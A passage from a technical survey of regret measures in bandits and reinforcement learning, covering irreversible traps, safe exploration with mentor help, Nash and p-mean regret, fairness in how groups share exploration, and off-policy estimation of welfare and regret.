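An infinite diameter does not always make learning hopeless. In a task that ends when the learner reaches a goal, for example, some states may be unreachable from others. *No-Regret Exploration in Goal-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that the usual bound may then be vacuous, and replaces the diameter with the time needed to reach the goal. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2018) studies environments in which the learner doesn't know whether some states can be reached at all. In one version of its example, a certain action has a small probability each time of leading to an average reward of 1. In the other version, it never does,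 and the best average is 1/2. Without prior knowledge, an efficient learner has to keep checking, so its regret in the second version can't be logarithmic, although it can still be of order $\sqrt{T}$. Unreachable states are a much less serious problem than states the learner can't leave.

### Counting poor decisions

Even where recovery is possible, regret adds up losses without regard to how they are distributed among people. Total regret is 10 whether ten patients in a thousand each lose 1 and the rest lose nothing, or all thousand each lose 0.01. A doctor would hardly consider ten severe complications equivalent to a thousand trivial side effects.

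Probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantees instead limit the number of poor decisions. An algorithm is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-PAC if, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the number of episodes in which its policy falls short of the best policy by more than $\varepsilon$ stays below a stated limit. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, there are 10 such episodes in the first case above and 0 in the second.

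*Unifying PAC and Regret* (Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill, 2017) describes how an algorithm can satisfy either a PAC or a regret guarantee and still make suboptimal decisions indefinitely. A PAC algorithm may fall short of the best policy by $\varepsilon/2$ in every episode forever, and many do, because they stop learning once they have a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best. An algorithm with the best possible regret rate may still give infinitely many patients the worst treatment, as long as it does so more and more rarely.

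No algorithm can have both a sublinear bound on expected regret and a finite PAC bound for small $\varepsilon$, even with only two options and success-or-failure outcomes. A finite PAC bound requires the learner, with high probability, to stop trying the option that looks worse. This leaves some chance that it has abandoned the better option and will lose a constant amount in every later round.

Dann and colleagues' solution, Uniform-PAC, limits the number of poor episodes for every $\varepsilon$ at once, again with probability at least $1-\delta$. An algorithm that meets this standard converges to the best policy and has a regret bound, both with high probability. This doesn't contradict the impossibility result, which concerns expected regret. The guarantee can fail with probability up to $\delta$, in which case the algorithm may lose a constant amount per episode.

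Existing algorithms didn't qualify. Some stopped improving, and others used confidence margins that grow with the logarithm of the total number of episodes, which makes a learner return to every action in every state infinitely often. Dann and colleagues built UBEV, which qualifies because its margins depend on how often the learner has tried each action and shrink almost as fast as statistical theory allows. But UBEV also relies on a fresh start after every episode.

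### An untried action that can't be undone

Suppose a safe action gives a reward of 0.5 each round, and the only other action is untried. In the good world, trying it once makes the reward 1 in that round and every later one. In the bad world, trying it once makes the reward 0 from then on. The learner is not told which world it is in.

Let $N$ be the number of rounds that the learner spends on the safe action before it tries the other, with $N = T$ if it never does. The two worlds look identical until that moment, so $N$ has the same distribution in both. In the good world, the best policy tries the new action at once, and the learner loses 0.5 for each round of delay. In the bad world, the best policy never tries it, and the learner loses 0.5 for each round after the attempt. So

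$$\mathbb{E}[R_T^{\text{good}}] = 0.5\,\mathbb{E}[N], \qquad \mathbb{E}[R_T^{\text{bad}}] = 0.5\,(T - \mathbb{E}[N]).$$

These add up to $0.5\,T$, so at least one of them is $0.25\,T$ or more, and no learner can have a smaller worst-case loss than $0.25\,T$. A learner can match this bound by flipping a coin at the start to decide whether to try the new action immediately or not at all. It then loses exactly $0.25\,T$ in each world.

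One try reveals everything, but too late for the learner to use the information. If the learner could return to the safe action after 20 rounds on average, it would lose only about 10 from a try in the bad world. It would also help if many people each had their own run, because one person's try would then inform everyone else, even though that person would still be trapped. A company relies on such shared information when it tests a product update on a few users first.

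In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem and classify the assumptions researchers use to get around it. Most researchers assume the learner can recover from every error. Others give it enough prior knowledge to avoid disaster, or let it ask for help. Some avoid the problem by defining regret relative to a policy that starts from the learner's current state. Under that definition, a learner in the bad world that has just tried the new action has no further regret, since nothing it could do from there would yield more than 0.

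### External regret and policy regret

External regret compares a learner with alternatives on the situations the learner actually met. Policy regret compares it with how an alternative would have done if used from the beginning, in the situations that alternative would have met.

Suppose the learner in the app example sends a reminder on every responsive day. It gets 0.5 walks on those days, compared with 0.3 for silence, and 0.1 on annoyed days whatever it does. Its external regret is zero, so an auditor checking the records day by day would find no fault with it. However, its policy regret is about 0.12 walks per day, because a user who had never received a reminder would not have been annoyed on most of the days when this user was annoyed.

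In *Where Should Learning Live?*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) apply the distinction to language-model systems that adapt while in use. Before each task, such a system uses feedback on earlier tasks to choose a configuration, which consists of a prompt and a set of model parameters. When a coding agent switches to a new configuration, the new one works with the files that the old one edited.

One formal example has two configurations and $T$ rounds. The first choice leads permanently to either a good state, where both configurations have a loss of 0 per round, or a bad state, where both have a loss of 1. A learner that chooses wrongly has zero external regret, because the alternative would have done just as badly in the bad state. Its policy regret is $T-1$, because the other configuration would have avoided those losses.

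A cleverer method can't prevent this either. If the learner doesn't know in advance which configuration leads where, it must choose one of them with probability at least $1/2$. In an environment where that choice is wrong, its expected policy regret is at least $(T-1)/2$. This is worse than in the trap above because the learner has no safe action.

Policy regret can grow sublinearly if each choice stops affecting results after a fixed number of rounds $m$. Kim and colleagues prove a bound for a method that changes configuration only occasionally and is told, after each round, how every candidate would have done if it had been in use throughout. With ten candidates and 10,000 rounds, policy regret is at most about 107 if past choices have no influence and about 616 if their influence lasts four rounds. When the system observes only the results of its own choices, the bound grows like $T^{2/3}$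 instead of $\sqrt{T}$.

Other experiments used the language model Qwen3.5-9B to translate questions into database queries. On Spider, a set of separate questions, one learner chose among 6 configurations that differed only in their text, and another chose among 24 that could also differ in their parameters. The text-only learner had lower regret relative to its own candidates but failed on more questions, because its candidates didn't include the best configurations. This is the familiar problem of measuring regret against weak alternatives, and it didn't depend on the effects of earlier decisions.

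History did matter in SParC, a set of dialogues in which the model's earlier queries remained in view. Two learners chose each configuration equally often overall, but one switched between configurations much less. The one that switched more had a slightly lower estimated loss, but Kim and colleagues don't conclude that switching less is harmful. The history was reset after each dialogue, so these experiments couldn't produce permanent damage like that in the formal example.

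External regret can still be a useful measure when past choices affect later options. Palma Foster and Tardos (2026), in *Learning in Strategic Queuing with Geometric Recharge*, study a router that sends data packets to several servers. A server that accepts a packet stays busy until it finishes processing, so past choices affect which servers are free. They prove that any learner whose external regret per round goes to zero gets at least 77% of the best policy's throughput in the long run. In this system, busy servers always become free again, whereas the damage in Kim and colleagues' example is permanent.

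### Keeping total reward near that of the existing policy

Since unrestricted exploration can be so costly, many methods restrict it. One approach assumes that there is already a policy in use with a known average reward $\mu_0$. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, require that at every time $t$ the total expected reward so far satisfies

$$\sum_{s=1}^{t} \mu_{A_s} \;\ge\; (1-\alpha)\,\mu_0\, t,$$

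where $\alpha$ is the share of the existing policy's reward that the operator is willing to risk. The learner uses a new option only if the constraint would hold even on a pessimistic estimate of what the new options are worth. Otherwise it uses the existing policy, which builds up a reserve.

Suppose the existing treatment cures 50% of patients and $\alpha$ is 10%. At first, the learner must allow for the possibility that a new treatment might cure nobody. If $k$ of the first $n$ patients receive it, the guaranteed number of cures is $0.5(n-k)$. This must be at least $0.45n$, so $k$ can be at most $n/10$, and the tenth patient is the first who can get the new treatment. As the new treatment cures patients, the pessimistic estimate of its cure rate rises and the learner can use it more often.

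Limiting the shortfall slows learning. Up to logarithmic factors, the method's worst-case regret is the usual amount plus a term proportional to $K/(\alpha\mu_0)$, where $K$ is the number of options. Halving the permitted shortfall doubles this term, but the term hardly grows with the number of patients.

The constraint protects the total number of cures but not any particular patient. If a new option does well early on, the surplus can allow risky trials on later patients. The constraint also doesn't protect against traps. If the tenth patient's treatment permanently reduced the reward to zero, the total would stay at 4.5 cures, and the constraint would fail from the eleventh patient onwards.

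### Limiting harm in every round

A stricter rule limits the expected harm of each decision. Suppose the existing policy harms 2% of people, the limit is 5%, and a new action might harm everyone who receives it. If the system gives the new action to a random share $x$ of people, then $0.02(1-x) + x \le 0.05$ must hold, so $x$ can be at most about 3%. No one's risk exceeds 5% before the random draw, and better results for other people cannot offset a higher risk.

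If the existing policy already harmed 5% of people, the share would be zero and the system would learn nothing about the new action, so the existing policy has to harm fewer people than the limit allows. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) discusses two algorithms that are guaranteed to satisfy safety limits that are unknown at the start. Both require a known policy that satisfies the limits with room to spare, observation of the harm that occurs, and a fresh start at intervals. The last two requirements are hard to meet when harm is delayed or permanent.

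### Starting from past data or a simulator

In the trap example, a single record of someone who had tried the new action would show which world the learner was in. Past data like this can replace exploration, so nobody new has to take the risk. But the data must include the action in question and, as with selective labels, a cautious institution has the least data on the actions it has always avoided.

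A simulator can supply outcomes for actions that nobody has taken, but more simulation won't remove its errors. Kim and colleagues bound the effect of such errors in the setting where a choice's influence wears off. If the simulated loss of every candidate is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth in each round, and the errors don't depend on the learner's own random choices, the policy-regret bound rises by at most $2\varepsilon$ per round. An error of 0.01 can add 200 to the bound over 10,000 rounds and 2,000 over 100,000, so the bound is no longer sublinear unless the simulator improves during learning. Their result doesn't cover permanent effects, where a simulator that didn't model the trap would lead the learner into it.

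### Asking a human before unfamiliar actions

A learner can also find out about a dangerous action by asking someone who already knows. In both papers by Plaut and colleagues, the learner can query a mentor, who shows what they would do in the current situation. The aim is to do nearly as well as the mentor while asking less and less often.

In the 2024 paper, Plaut and colleagues prove that, in general, a learner with access to a mentor either keeps asking for help at a steady rate or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor could avoid catastrophe with certainty. The positive result needs two further assumptions. The mentor's policy must belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn from examples, and advice must carry over between similar situations. For example, if an action is safe for a patient with a 3 mm spot on an X-ray, it should be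 about as safe for one with a 3.1 mm spot.

With those assumptions, the algorithm uses an ordinary learning method to propose an action. It then checks whether the mentor chose that action in a similar earlier situation. If so, it takes the action; otherwise, it queries the mentor and copies the mentor's action. It also occasionally queries the mentor at random to keep improving its proposals.

The 2024 guarantee concerns only safety. The extra risk of catastrophe compared with the mentor, summed over the whole run, goes to zero as the planned run gets longer. The 2025 paper uses this result to derive a guarantee on reward. It splits regret into the loss from taking worse actions than the mentor would in the same situations and the loss from ending up in worse situations than the mentor would have reached. Plaut and colleagues show that a learner that reliably avoids catastrophe keeps both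 losses small. Since they compare the learner with the mentor's own separate run, regret includes the loss from falling into a trap, even if the learner then does as well as possible inside it.

The price is the number of questions. If $n$ numbers describe a situation, both regret and queries grow roughly like

$$T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}.$$

Ignoring constants, a million decisions would need about 32,000 queries if each situation is described by one number, 100,000 if it is described by two and 530,000 if it is described by ten. With ten numbers, the mentor makes more than half of the decisions. Plaut and colleagues suggest that past data could reduce the number of queries, because the mentor would no longer have to cover every kind of situation from scratch. The method also requires the learner to measure perfectly how similar two situations are. A learner that mistook an unfamiliar situation for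 a familiar one would act without asking, and detecting unfamiliar inputs reliably is still an open problem.

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, drop the similarity measure and make the agent pessimistic instead. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes that rewards as low as a large negative number $-L$ are possible. Once it has been getting good rewards, it sees a novel plan as risking a large loss for little gain. When its expected value falls to −1 or below, a mentor takes over. Mentors also take over at random, with probability $t^{-1/3}$ at step $t$, or about 15,000 times in the first million steps.

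The agent's prospects provably come close to those of its best mentor, or exceed them, at all but roughly $T^{2/3}$ of the first $T$ steps. This comparison starts from the agent's own history, so earlier mistakes don't count against the agent. A separate safety result covers part of that gap. If a short computer program can recognise a type of event, the agent's own optimising policy won't cause it unless a mentor has already done so. The result therefore doesn't protect against disasters that mentors cause, or those too complicated for a short program to recognise.

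The agent is also an idealisation that no computer can run exactly. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) examines whether an approximate version would defer to its mentor at the right times. If the approximation's predictions differ from the ideal ones by at most $b$ (in total variation, a distance between probability distributions), its decision to defer is guaranteed to match the ideal agent's only when the expected value is more than $(L+1)b$ from the threshold. With $L$ = 99 and $b$ = 0.01, that margin is 1 even if the agent plans perfectly. A more pessimistic agent needs more accurate predictions.

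### Relying on variety among people

Slivkins and colleagues showed that greedy learning can succeed without deliberate exploration if people differ enough. Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2021) call one such condition covariate diversity in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*.

Suppose everyone's outcome on treatment A is known, and the extra benefit of treatment B is $\beta x$, where $\beta$ is unknown and $x$ is a measurement that is positive for some patients and negative for others. If the learner's current estimate of $\beta$ is positive, it gives B to patients with positive $x$, and if the estimate is negative, it gives B to those with negative $x$. Either way, some patients receive B and each result improves the estimate, so the learner eventually corrects a wrong estimate.

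Bastani and colleagues prove that a purely greedy learner's regret grows only logarithmically when there are two options whose rewards depend linearly on such measurements and some further technical conditions hold. This learner never gives a patient a treatment it rates below another, which avoids one ethical objection to exploration. But its early estimates are poor, so early patients bear more of the mistakes.

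The condition fails if B's benefit also includes a part that is the same for everyone, so that it equals $a + \beta x$. A few bad results can then permanently stop the learner from choosing B, by making the estimate of $a$ so low that B looks worse for every patient. Bastani and colleagues therefore also propose Greedy-First, which starts greedily and explores only if the data indicate that greedy learning is failing. Greedy learning also doesn't protect against traps, because the action that looks best on present evidence may be irreversible.

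## Who bears the cost of exploration

Suppose a system treats 100 people, and the best option has an expected value of 0.8 for each of them, such as an 80% chance of recovery. The first ten people get an option worth 0.1 and the other ninety get the best one. The average expected value is 0.73, so average regret (cumulative regret divided by the number of people) is 0.07. Average regret would be the same if everyone had an expected value of 0.73, although in the example ten people lose seven-eighths of the expected value they could have had.

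### The geometric mean and Nash regret

Barman, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness and Welfare Quantification for Regret in Multi-Armed Bandits*, propose a measure that separates the two cases. It replaces the ordinary average with the geometric mean, which multiplies the $T$ values together and takes the $T$-th root:

$$\text{NR}_T = \mu^* - \left(\prod_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}[\mu_{A_t}]\right)^{1/T},$$

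where $A_t$ is the option that person $t$ gets. Economists call the geometric mean of people's values Nash social welfare, hence the name Nash regret. In the ten-and-ninety case the geometric mean is $0.1^{0.1} \times 0.8^{0.9} \approx 0.65$, so Nash regret is about 0.15. If everyone had 0.73, the geometric mean would also be 0.73 and Nash regret would be 0.07.

The difference arises because the geometric mean depends on ratios. Halving one person's value from 0.8 to 0.4 lowers the mean by the same factor as halving another's from 0.1 to 0.05, although the first person loses eight times as much. Suppose a change would take 0.1 from someone at 0.8 to help someone at 0.1. A planner who maximises the sum would accept it only if the second person gained more than 0.1. A planner who maximises the geometric mean would require a gain of more than about 0.014. A planner who looks only at the worst-off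 person's value would accept any gain, provided nobody else was left at 0.1.

Because only ratios matter, the result depends heavily on what counts as zero. Suppose the best treatment has a 99% survival rate, and 90 of 100 patients get it while the other ten get one with a 90% rate. Those ten have ten times the risk of death, yet Nash regret is 0.0094, only slightly more than the average regret of 0.0090. The measure penalises leaving someone with almost none of a good thing, but it gives little extra weight to a large proportional increase in a small risk.

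### Whether a lottery spreads the burden

The values in the formula are expectations formed before the programme starts. If a lottery picks the ten people who get the poor option, everyone has an expected value of 0.73 beforehand. Nash regret then drops from 0.15 to 0.07, even though ten people still end up with an option worth 0.1.

Barman and colleagues considered two alternatives to their own measure. One uses people's actual outcomes, but then a single failure makes the product zero, even if the system gave everyone the best option. The other uses the true value of the option each person received. They prefer their own measure because it assesses each person's prospects in advance.

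Ghosh (2026), in *Nash Social Welfare for Multi Armed Bandits*, argues for calculating regret from the options people actually received. A population of patients goes through only one sequence of treatments, so an average over other possible sequences doesn't describe what happened to them. By this measure, regret in the lottery example is 0.15 whoever draws the ten bad places.

The stricter measure needs the stronger assumption that every option has a value above zero. Otherwise, giving one person an option worth zero makes the geometric mean for the whole run zero. Under this assumption, Ghosh proves that a learner can keep regret to the order of $\sqrt{K/T}$ for $K$ options, up to logarithmic factors, the same rate as for the original measure. So the choice between the two measures depends less on what a learner can achieve than on whether a fair chance of the better option compensates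 someone who then gets the worse one.

### Why upper confidence bounds can fail

The upper confidence bound method (UCB) has low average regret, but Barman and colleagues construct a case in which its Nash regret is nearly 1, the highest possible. One option always succeeds, and the other succeeds with probability $(2e)^{-T}$, which is practically zero. Because the results are almost certain, one can predict with near certainty which people UCB will give the bad option. There are at least $\ln T$ of these people, each with an expected value of at most $e^{-T}$. The product of their values is at most $e^{-T\ln T}$, whose $T$-th root is $1/T$, so Nash regret is at least $1 - 1/T$.

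With 10,000 people, UCB would give the bad option to about 17. Average regret would be about 0.002 and Nash regret at least 0.9999. Nash regret is that high only because the bad option is almost worthless. If the bad option succeeded 1% of the time and 17 people received it, Nash regret would be only about 0.008. The example rules out a general guarantee for UCB, but it doesn't show that UCB usually treats a few people terribly.

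The repair has two parts. First, the system assigns options at random for a while, so that everyone in this phase has an expected value of at least $\mu^*/K$. Then it repeatedly chooses the option with the highest Nash confidence bound,

$$\hat\mu_a + 4\sqrt{\frac{\hat\mu_a \ln T}{n_a}},$$

where $\hat\mu_a$ is the option's average result so far and $n_a$ the number of people who have received it. In UCB the margin depends only on $n_a$. Here it also shrinks with the average, so an option that has nearly always failed gets little further benefit of the doubt. A version that decides from the data when to end the random phase has a Nash regret of order $\sqrt{K \ln T/T}$. No method can do much better, because Nash regret is never lower than average regret.

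These results are meant for long programmes. With two options, the basic version assigns about 8,200 people at random in a programme of 10,000, and about 101,000 in a programme of a million. The constants in its formula were chosen to make the proof work, so a practical version would presumably explore less.

Random assignment also protects early people poorly when there are many options. If only one option in a thousand has any value, a random choice is worth, on average, a thousandth of the best. Sawarni, Pal and Barman (2023), in *Nash Regret Guarantees for Linear Bandits*, address this when an option's value is a linear function of known features. They weight the random choice so that the share of the best value each early person can expect depends on the number of features, not the number of options.

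### From the average to the worst-off person

*Revisiting Social Welfare in Bandits* (Sarkar, Pandey and Chowdhury, 2025) shows that the special confidence bound is unnecessary. Its method repeatedly tries all the options in random order until one is clearly good, then switches to ordinary UCB. The random phase is longer when the best option has a low value, because distinguishing it from a worthless one takes more data. By the time UCB takes over, it has enough data to avoid options far below the best.

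Sarkar and colleagues also make weaker assumptions than Barman and colleagues, who require every individual result to lie between 0 and 1. Sarkar and colleagues allow negative results, as when a treatment harms some patients, provided that no option has a negative average. They consider this condition reasonable for trials, because researchers usually screen out treatments that are harmful on average. *Improved Algorithms for Nash Welfare in Linear Bandits* (2026) also allows negative individual results, for options described by features.

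The same method works for a whole family of measures, which replace the geometric mean with the power mean

$$\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}[\mu_{A_t}]^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}.$$

The ordinary average is the case $p = 1$. As $p$ approaches 0 the power mean becomes the geometric mean, and as $p$ goes to minus infinity it becomes the worst-off person's value. The difference between $\mu^*$ and the power mean is the p-mean regret. For the ten-and-ninety case, the values are:

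| $p$ | Power mean | p-mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary average) | 0.73 | 0.07 |
| 0 (geometric mean) | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| −1 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| −10 | 0.13 | 0.67 |
| −∞ (worst-off person) | 0.10 | 0.70 |

For $p$ between 0 and 1, the guarantee is of order $\sqrt{K/T}$, up to logarithmic factors. For negative $p$ it worsens quickly, because it contains a factor of $K^{(|p|+1)/2}$. With ten options and $p = -5$, ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound is informative only after about 25 million people. Sarkar and colleagues call this "no free fairness", but they haven't proved that no other method could do better.

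At the extreme, where only the worst-off person counts, no method can guarantee a small shortfall. Suppose one of two options is worth 0.8 and the other 0.1, and nobody knows which is which. No rule can guarantee the first person an expected value above 0.45 in both cases. The worst-off person's expected shortfall from the better option can therefore stay at 0.35 or more, however many people follow.

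All of these measures treat each round as a new person. When the same people return, a planner may want to compare what each of them gets over time. *Online Social Welfare Function-based Resource Allocation* (Pardeshi, Foubert and Singh, 2026) studies this case, with examples such as a health programme that allocates visits among its patients. Suppose there is one visit a week, worth 0.8 to one patient and 0.4 to another. Giving every visit to the first patient maximises the sum of their benefits, splitting the visits equally maximises the geometric mean, and giving the second patient two-thirds of them does the best for the worse-off patient.

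### Free riding

Average regret and Nash regret don't depend on who the ten people are, so both stay the same even if all ten belong to one minority. But groups can differ in how much they explore and how much they gain from other people's exploration.

Jung, Kannan and Lutz (2020), in *Quantifying the Burden of Exploration and the Unfairness of Free Riding*, study a free rider, a learner who can watch others learn, like a diner who reads restaurant reviews before choosing. The regret of a learner on its own grows at least logarithmically over time. A free rider can keep its regret below a constant if someone else has tried every option at least $c \ln t$ times by each round $t$, for a large enough constant $c$. The chance that the other person's data mislead the free rider then falls so fast that the expected total number of mistakes stays finite.

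Sometimes the free rider doesn't need to see the results of another person's choices. If that person has sublinear regret with high probability, the free rider only needs to see how often they use each option, because they will end up using the best one most.

Free riding is harder when people differ. In the version with personal features, the free rider needs to know the others' features and results. The guarantee also requires the free rider's own features to be a combination of theirs with small weights, so it does not cover a patient unlike anyone in the data.

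### Dividing the burden by bargaining

*Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining* (Baek and Farias, 2021) examines how groups that share their data should divide the exploration. In its main example, groups A and B arrive equally often. Both can use option 1, only A can use option 2, and only B can use option 3. The rewards are normally distributed with variance 1 and means of 0, 0.5 and 0.7 respectively. Option 1 is the worse choice for both groups, but at least one of them has to try it to learn this.

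Each try causes a loss of 0.5 if someone from A makes it and 0.7 if someone from B does. By the Lai–Robbins limit, A would need about $8\ln T$ tries on its own and B about $4.1 \ln T$. If they share data, $8 \ln T$ tries are enough for both. The total loss is smallest if A makes all of them. A then loses as much as it would have alone, and B loses almost nothing.

This happens under UCB-type methods without anyone intending it. The upper confidence bound of option 1 rises slowly while nobody uses it. When it passes 0.5, the next person from A tries the option and the bound falls again, so it hardly ever reaches the 0.7 at which someone from B would try it. Baek and Farias prove that every method with the lowest possible long-run regret has this property. The group whose best available option is the worst gains nothing from sharing data. (If a shared option is the best one for some group,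 there is no conflict, because that group uses it anyway and the others learn about it for free.)

Their alternative uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the groups' savings compared with learning alone. If either group saves nothing, the product is zero. John Nash showed in 1950 that this is the only rule that meets four conditions:

- No other feasible division is better for one group without being worse for another.
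- Groups in identical positions get the same.
- The units in which each group measures its gains make no difference.
- Ruling out a division that the groups would not have chosen changes nothing.

*Collaborative Min-Max Regret in Grouped Multi-Armed Bandits* (Blanchard and Goyal, 2025) instead minimises the regret of the group with the most regret. The table applies each rule to groups A and B using the long-run formulas. All regrets are multiples of $\ln T$.

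| Rule | B's share of the tries | A's regret | B's regret | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each group learns alone | – | 4.0 | 2.9 | 6.9 |
| Lowest total | 0% | 4.0 | 0 | 4.0 |
| Nash bargaining | 26% | 3.0 | 1.4 | 4.4 |
| Lowest regret for the group that loses most | 42% | 2.3 | 2.3 | 4.7 |

Nash bargaining raises total regret by about 10% in the long run. Baek and Farias simulated this example 500 times with 3,000 arrivals and found an increase of 4.7%. Under the method that minimises total regret, B's regret stopped growing after about 200 arrivals.

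The share of total savings that bargaining loses depends on which groups can use which options. When Baek and Farias drew the available options at random, the median loss was 7% with three groups and under 2% with fifty. In a structure they chose because their theory suggested a large loss, the median was 33% with three groups and 52% with fifty.

They also applied the method to warfarin, a blood thinner whose right dose varies up to tenfold between patients. They fitted a linear model to records of about 5,700 patients, treated it as the truth, and calculated each group's long-run regret. The table shows their results for three racial groups, again as multiples of $\ln T$.

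| Group | Learning alone | Lowest total | Nash bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race A | 25.6 | 1.9 | 0.0 |
| Race B | 74.8 | 5.6 | 25.4 |
| Race C | 78.6 | 71.1 | 54.0 |
| Total | 179.1 | 78.6 | 79.4 |

When the aim is the lowest total regret, race C saves far less than the others. Bargaining more than triples race C's savings and raises total regret by only 1%, with most of the loss falling on race B. The paper's discussion identifies race B as the group that benefits, but its figures contradict this. When patients are grouped by age instead, bargaining raises the savings of those under 70 from 13.1 to 15.4, lowers those of older patients from 54.9 to 48.7, and reduces total savings by about 6%. No patients were treated according to these rules, and a real programme might end long before the long-run formulas became accurate.

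Blanchard and Goyal's guarantees apply when the number of rounds is limited. If all groups can use all options, sharing the exploration among $G$ groups divides each group's worst-case regret by about $\sqrt{G}$. If the groups have no options in common, sharing doesn't help.

### Whether one group's presence can harm another

In the bargaining example, B's presence neither helps nor harms A. *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (Raghavan et al., 2018) shows that a majority can make a minority worse off. Its example has two options of nearly equal value. The majority can use only option 1. Some of the minority can use only option 2, and the rest of the minority can use either.

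Because the options are so close, UCB's choice depends mostly on which one it has tried less. Without the majority, it tries option 2 more often, so it gives option 1 to the minority members who can use either. With the majority, it tries option 1 much more often, so it gives those members option 2. The majority's presence therefore harms them if option 2 is the worse one.

Baek and Farias reply that this depends on a fixed time horizon. The example makes the difference between the options too small to detect in the time available. If the difference stays fixed and the programme runs indefinitely, UCB eventually identifies the better option, and the extra loss is negligible compared with $\ln T$. In that long-run sense, the majority's data can only help the minority.

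The reply is correct about the long run, but real programmes end. If two treatments succeed about half the time and differ by one percentage point, detecting the difference with reasonable confidence takes roughly 20,000 people on each. A programme that treats 5,000 people will end well before that. But getting the worse treatment lowers each person's chance of success by only one percentage point. The example shows that harm is possible but small for each person.

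Raghavan and colleagues also prove that the harm nearly disappears if the system learns greedily and people's characteristics vary enough to make exploration unnecessary, as in the work of Bastani and colleagues.

### What equality is worth

A planner who cares only about total losses would accept any division of them that makes the total smaller. In the ten-and-ninety case, with 73 expected recoveries, this planner would refuse to switch to a design that gave everyone a 72% chance of recovery. The argument for refusing is that one fewer person would be expected to recover, and that person's recovery matters as much as anyone else's.

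The main objection is that the first ten people bear the burden of producing knowledge that only later people can use, since the ten have already been treated by the time the system identifies the better option. But anyone who objects has to decide how many recoveries to give up for a more equal division. A planner who uses the geometric mean would accept any equal chance of recovery above 65%, and so would give up as many as eight recoveries. A planner who considers only the worst-off person would accept an equal chance of 11%, which seems very hard to defend because it means 11 recoveries instead of 73.

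A lottery does not reduce the number of recoveries, so it should satisfy people who object only to unequal chances. It equalizes chances if all 100 people are present at the start or arrive in random order. Otherwise, people who fall ill early are more likely to get the poor option.

Suppose the first ten are a minority group, and that either group learning alone would have to try the poor option on ten people. The minority loses 7 expected recoveries and the majority loses none. Under Nash bargaining, each group would supply five of the ten. Each would then save 3.5 expected recoveries compared with learning alone. The total would still be 73, so a planner who cares only about the total would have no reason to object. The two positions conflict only when sharing the burden increases the total loss, as it does for groups A and B.

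In that case, the total-maximiser can answer that the minority is no worse off than it would have been alone. This assumes that the minority would have explored for itself. If it would instead have kept an existing treatment with a 50% success rate, its ten members would have had 5 expected recoveries instead of 1, and they get nothing in return for the 4 they lose.

Bargaining between groups also doesn't help the individuals who get the poor option. With five from each group, ten people still have a 10% chance of recovery, and Nash regret is still 0.15 if everyone knows in advance who those ten are. Bargaining also doesn't correct inequalities that would remain if everyone knew which options were best. Group A's best option is worth 0.5 and group B's is worth 0.7, a gap that Baek and Farias treat as a separate problem. The accumulated gap in acceptance rates that Rateike and colleagues measure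 can show that one group was accepted less often, but not which group's losses made the learning possible. None of these measures accounts for whether the people who bore the losses had agreed to do so.

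## Estimating welfare and regret from recorded decisions

A deployer can calculate effective utility from its own log. Regret is harder to calculate because the log has no results for policies the deployer didn't use. But if past decisions were partly random, some of them match what another policy would have done, and an analyst can use those cases to estimate how that policy would have performed.

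### Inverse propensity weighting

Suppose a lender accepts each of 100 risky-looking applicants with probability 0.1. It accepts ten, and six repay. Each repayment gains 0.5 and each default loses 0.5, so the realised gain is 6 × 0.5 − 4 × 0.5 = 1. Each accepted applicant counts as ten in the estimate, so the estimated gain from accepting all 100 is 1/0.1 = 10. The lender's estimated regret relative to accepting everyone is 10 − 1 = 9.

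This method is inverse propensity weighting, which *Design-based theory for causal inference from adaptive experiments* (2026) describes as standard for adaptive designs. The estimated value per person of a policy $\pi$ is

$$\hat V(\pi) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi(A_t \mid X_t)}{e_t(A_t)}\, R_t,$$

where $e_t(A_t)$, the propensity, is the probability with which the system chose the decision it actually made for person $t$. The estimate is right on average if the propensities are correct and the system gave some chance to every decision that $\pi$ might make.

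A single estimate can still be far off. If one of the six borrowers had defaulted instead, the realised gain would be 0, and so would the estimate for accepting everyone. With a true repayment rate of 60%, the estimate has a standard deviation of about 16 around its correct value of 10. Accepting half of the applicants would reduce the standard deviation to 7. At an acceptance probability of 0.1, the lender would have to consider about 1,000 such applicants before the expected gain was two standard errors above zero.

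The lender also has to record the probability of acceptance when it makes each decision, because nobody can reliably work it out afterwards. Ten acceptances in 100 could result from a probability of 0.1 for every applicant, or from 0.18 for half of them and 0.02 for the other half. In the second case, one loan to someone in the less favoured half moves the estimate by 0.5/0.02 = 25.

Weighting can't help when an option had zero probability of being chosen. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) examines 390,644 loan applications made to the American company LendingClub in 2012. Of these, 180,903 had credit scores below the company's minimum, and none of them led to a loan. UCB creates the same problem because it gives all options but one a probability of zero in each round.

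Regret is harder to estimate than welfare because the analyst doesn't know which policy is best, and the highest estimate is probably too high. If ten equally good policies have independent estimates with a standard error of 0.02, the highest will be about 0.03 too high on average, and the analyst would find regret where there is none. Choosing the policy on one part of the data and estimating its value on another avoids this bias.

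When decisions have lasting effects, estimates must weight whole sequences of decisions. If an app sent reminders with probability 0.5 each day, only about one user in 1,024 would go ten days without any. Estimating the value of never sending reminders over ten days therefore requires giving each of those users a weight of 1,024. Weighting each day separately would avoid such large weights, but it would evaluate not sending a reminder only in situations that earlier reminders had helped create, so it would miss most of the policy regret.

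### Doubly robust estimation

Predictions can reduce the noise. A doubly robust estimator starts from a predicted outcome for everyone and uses the observed outcomes to correct it. For option $a$, person $t$ contributes

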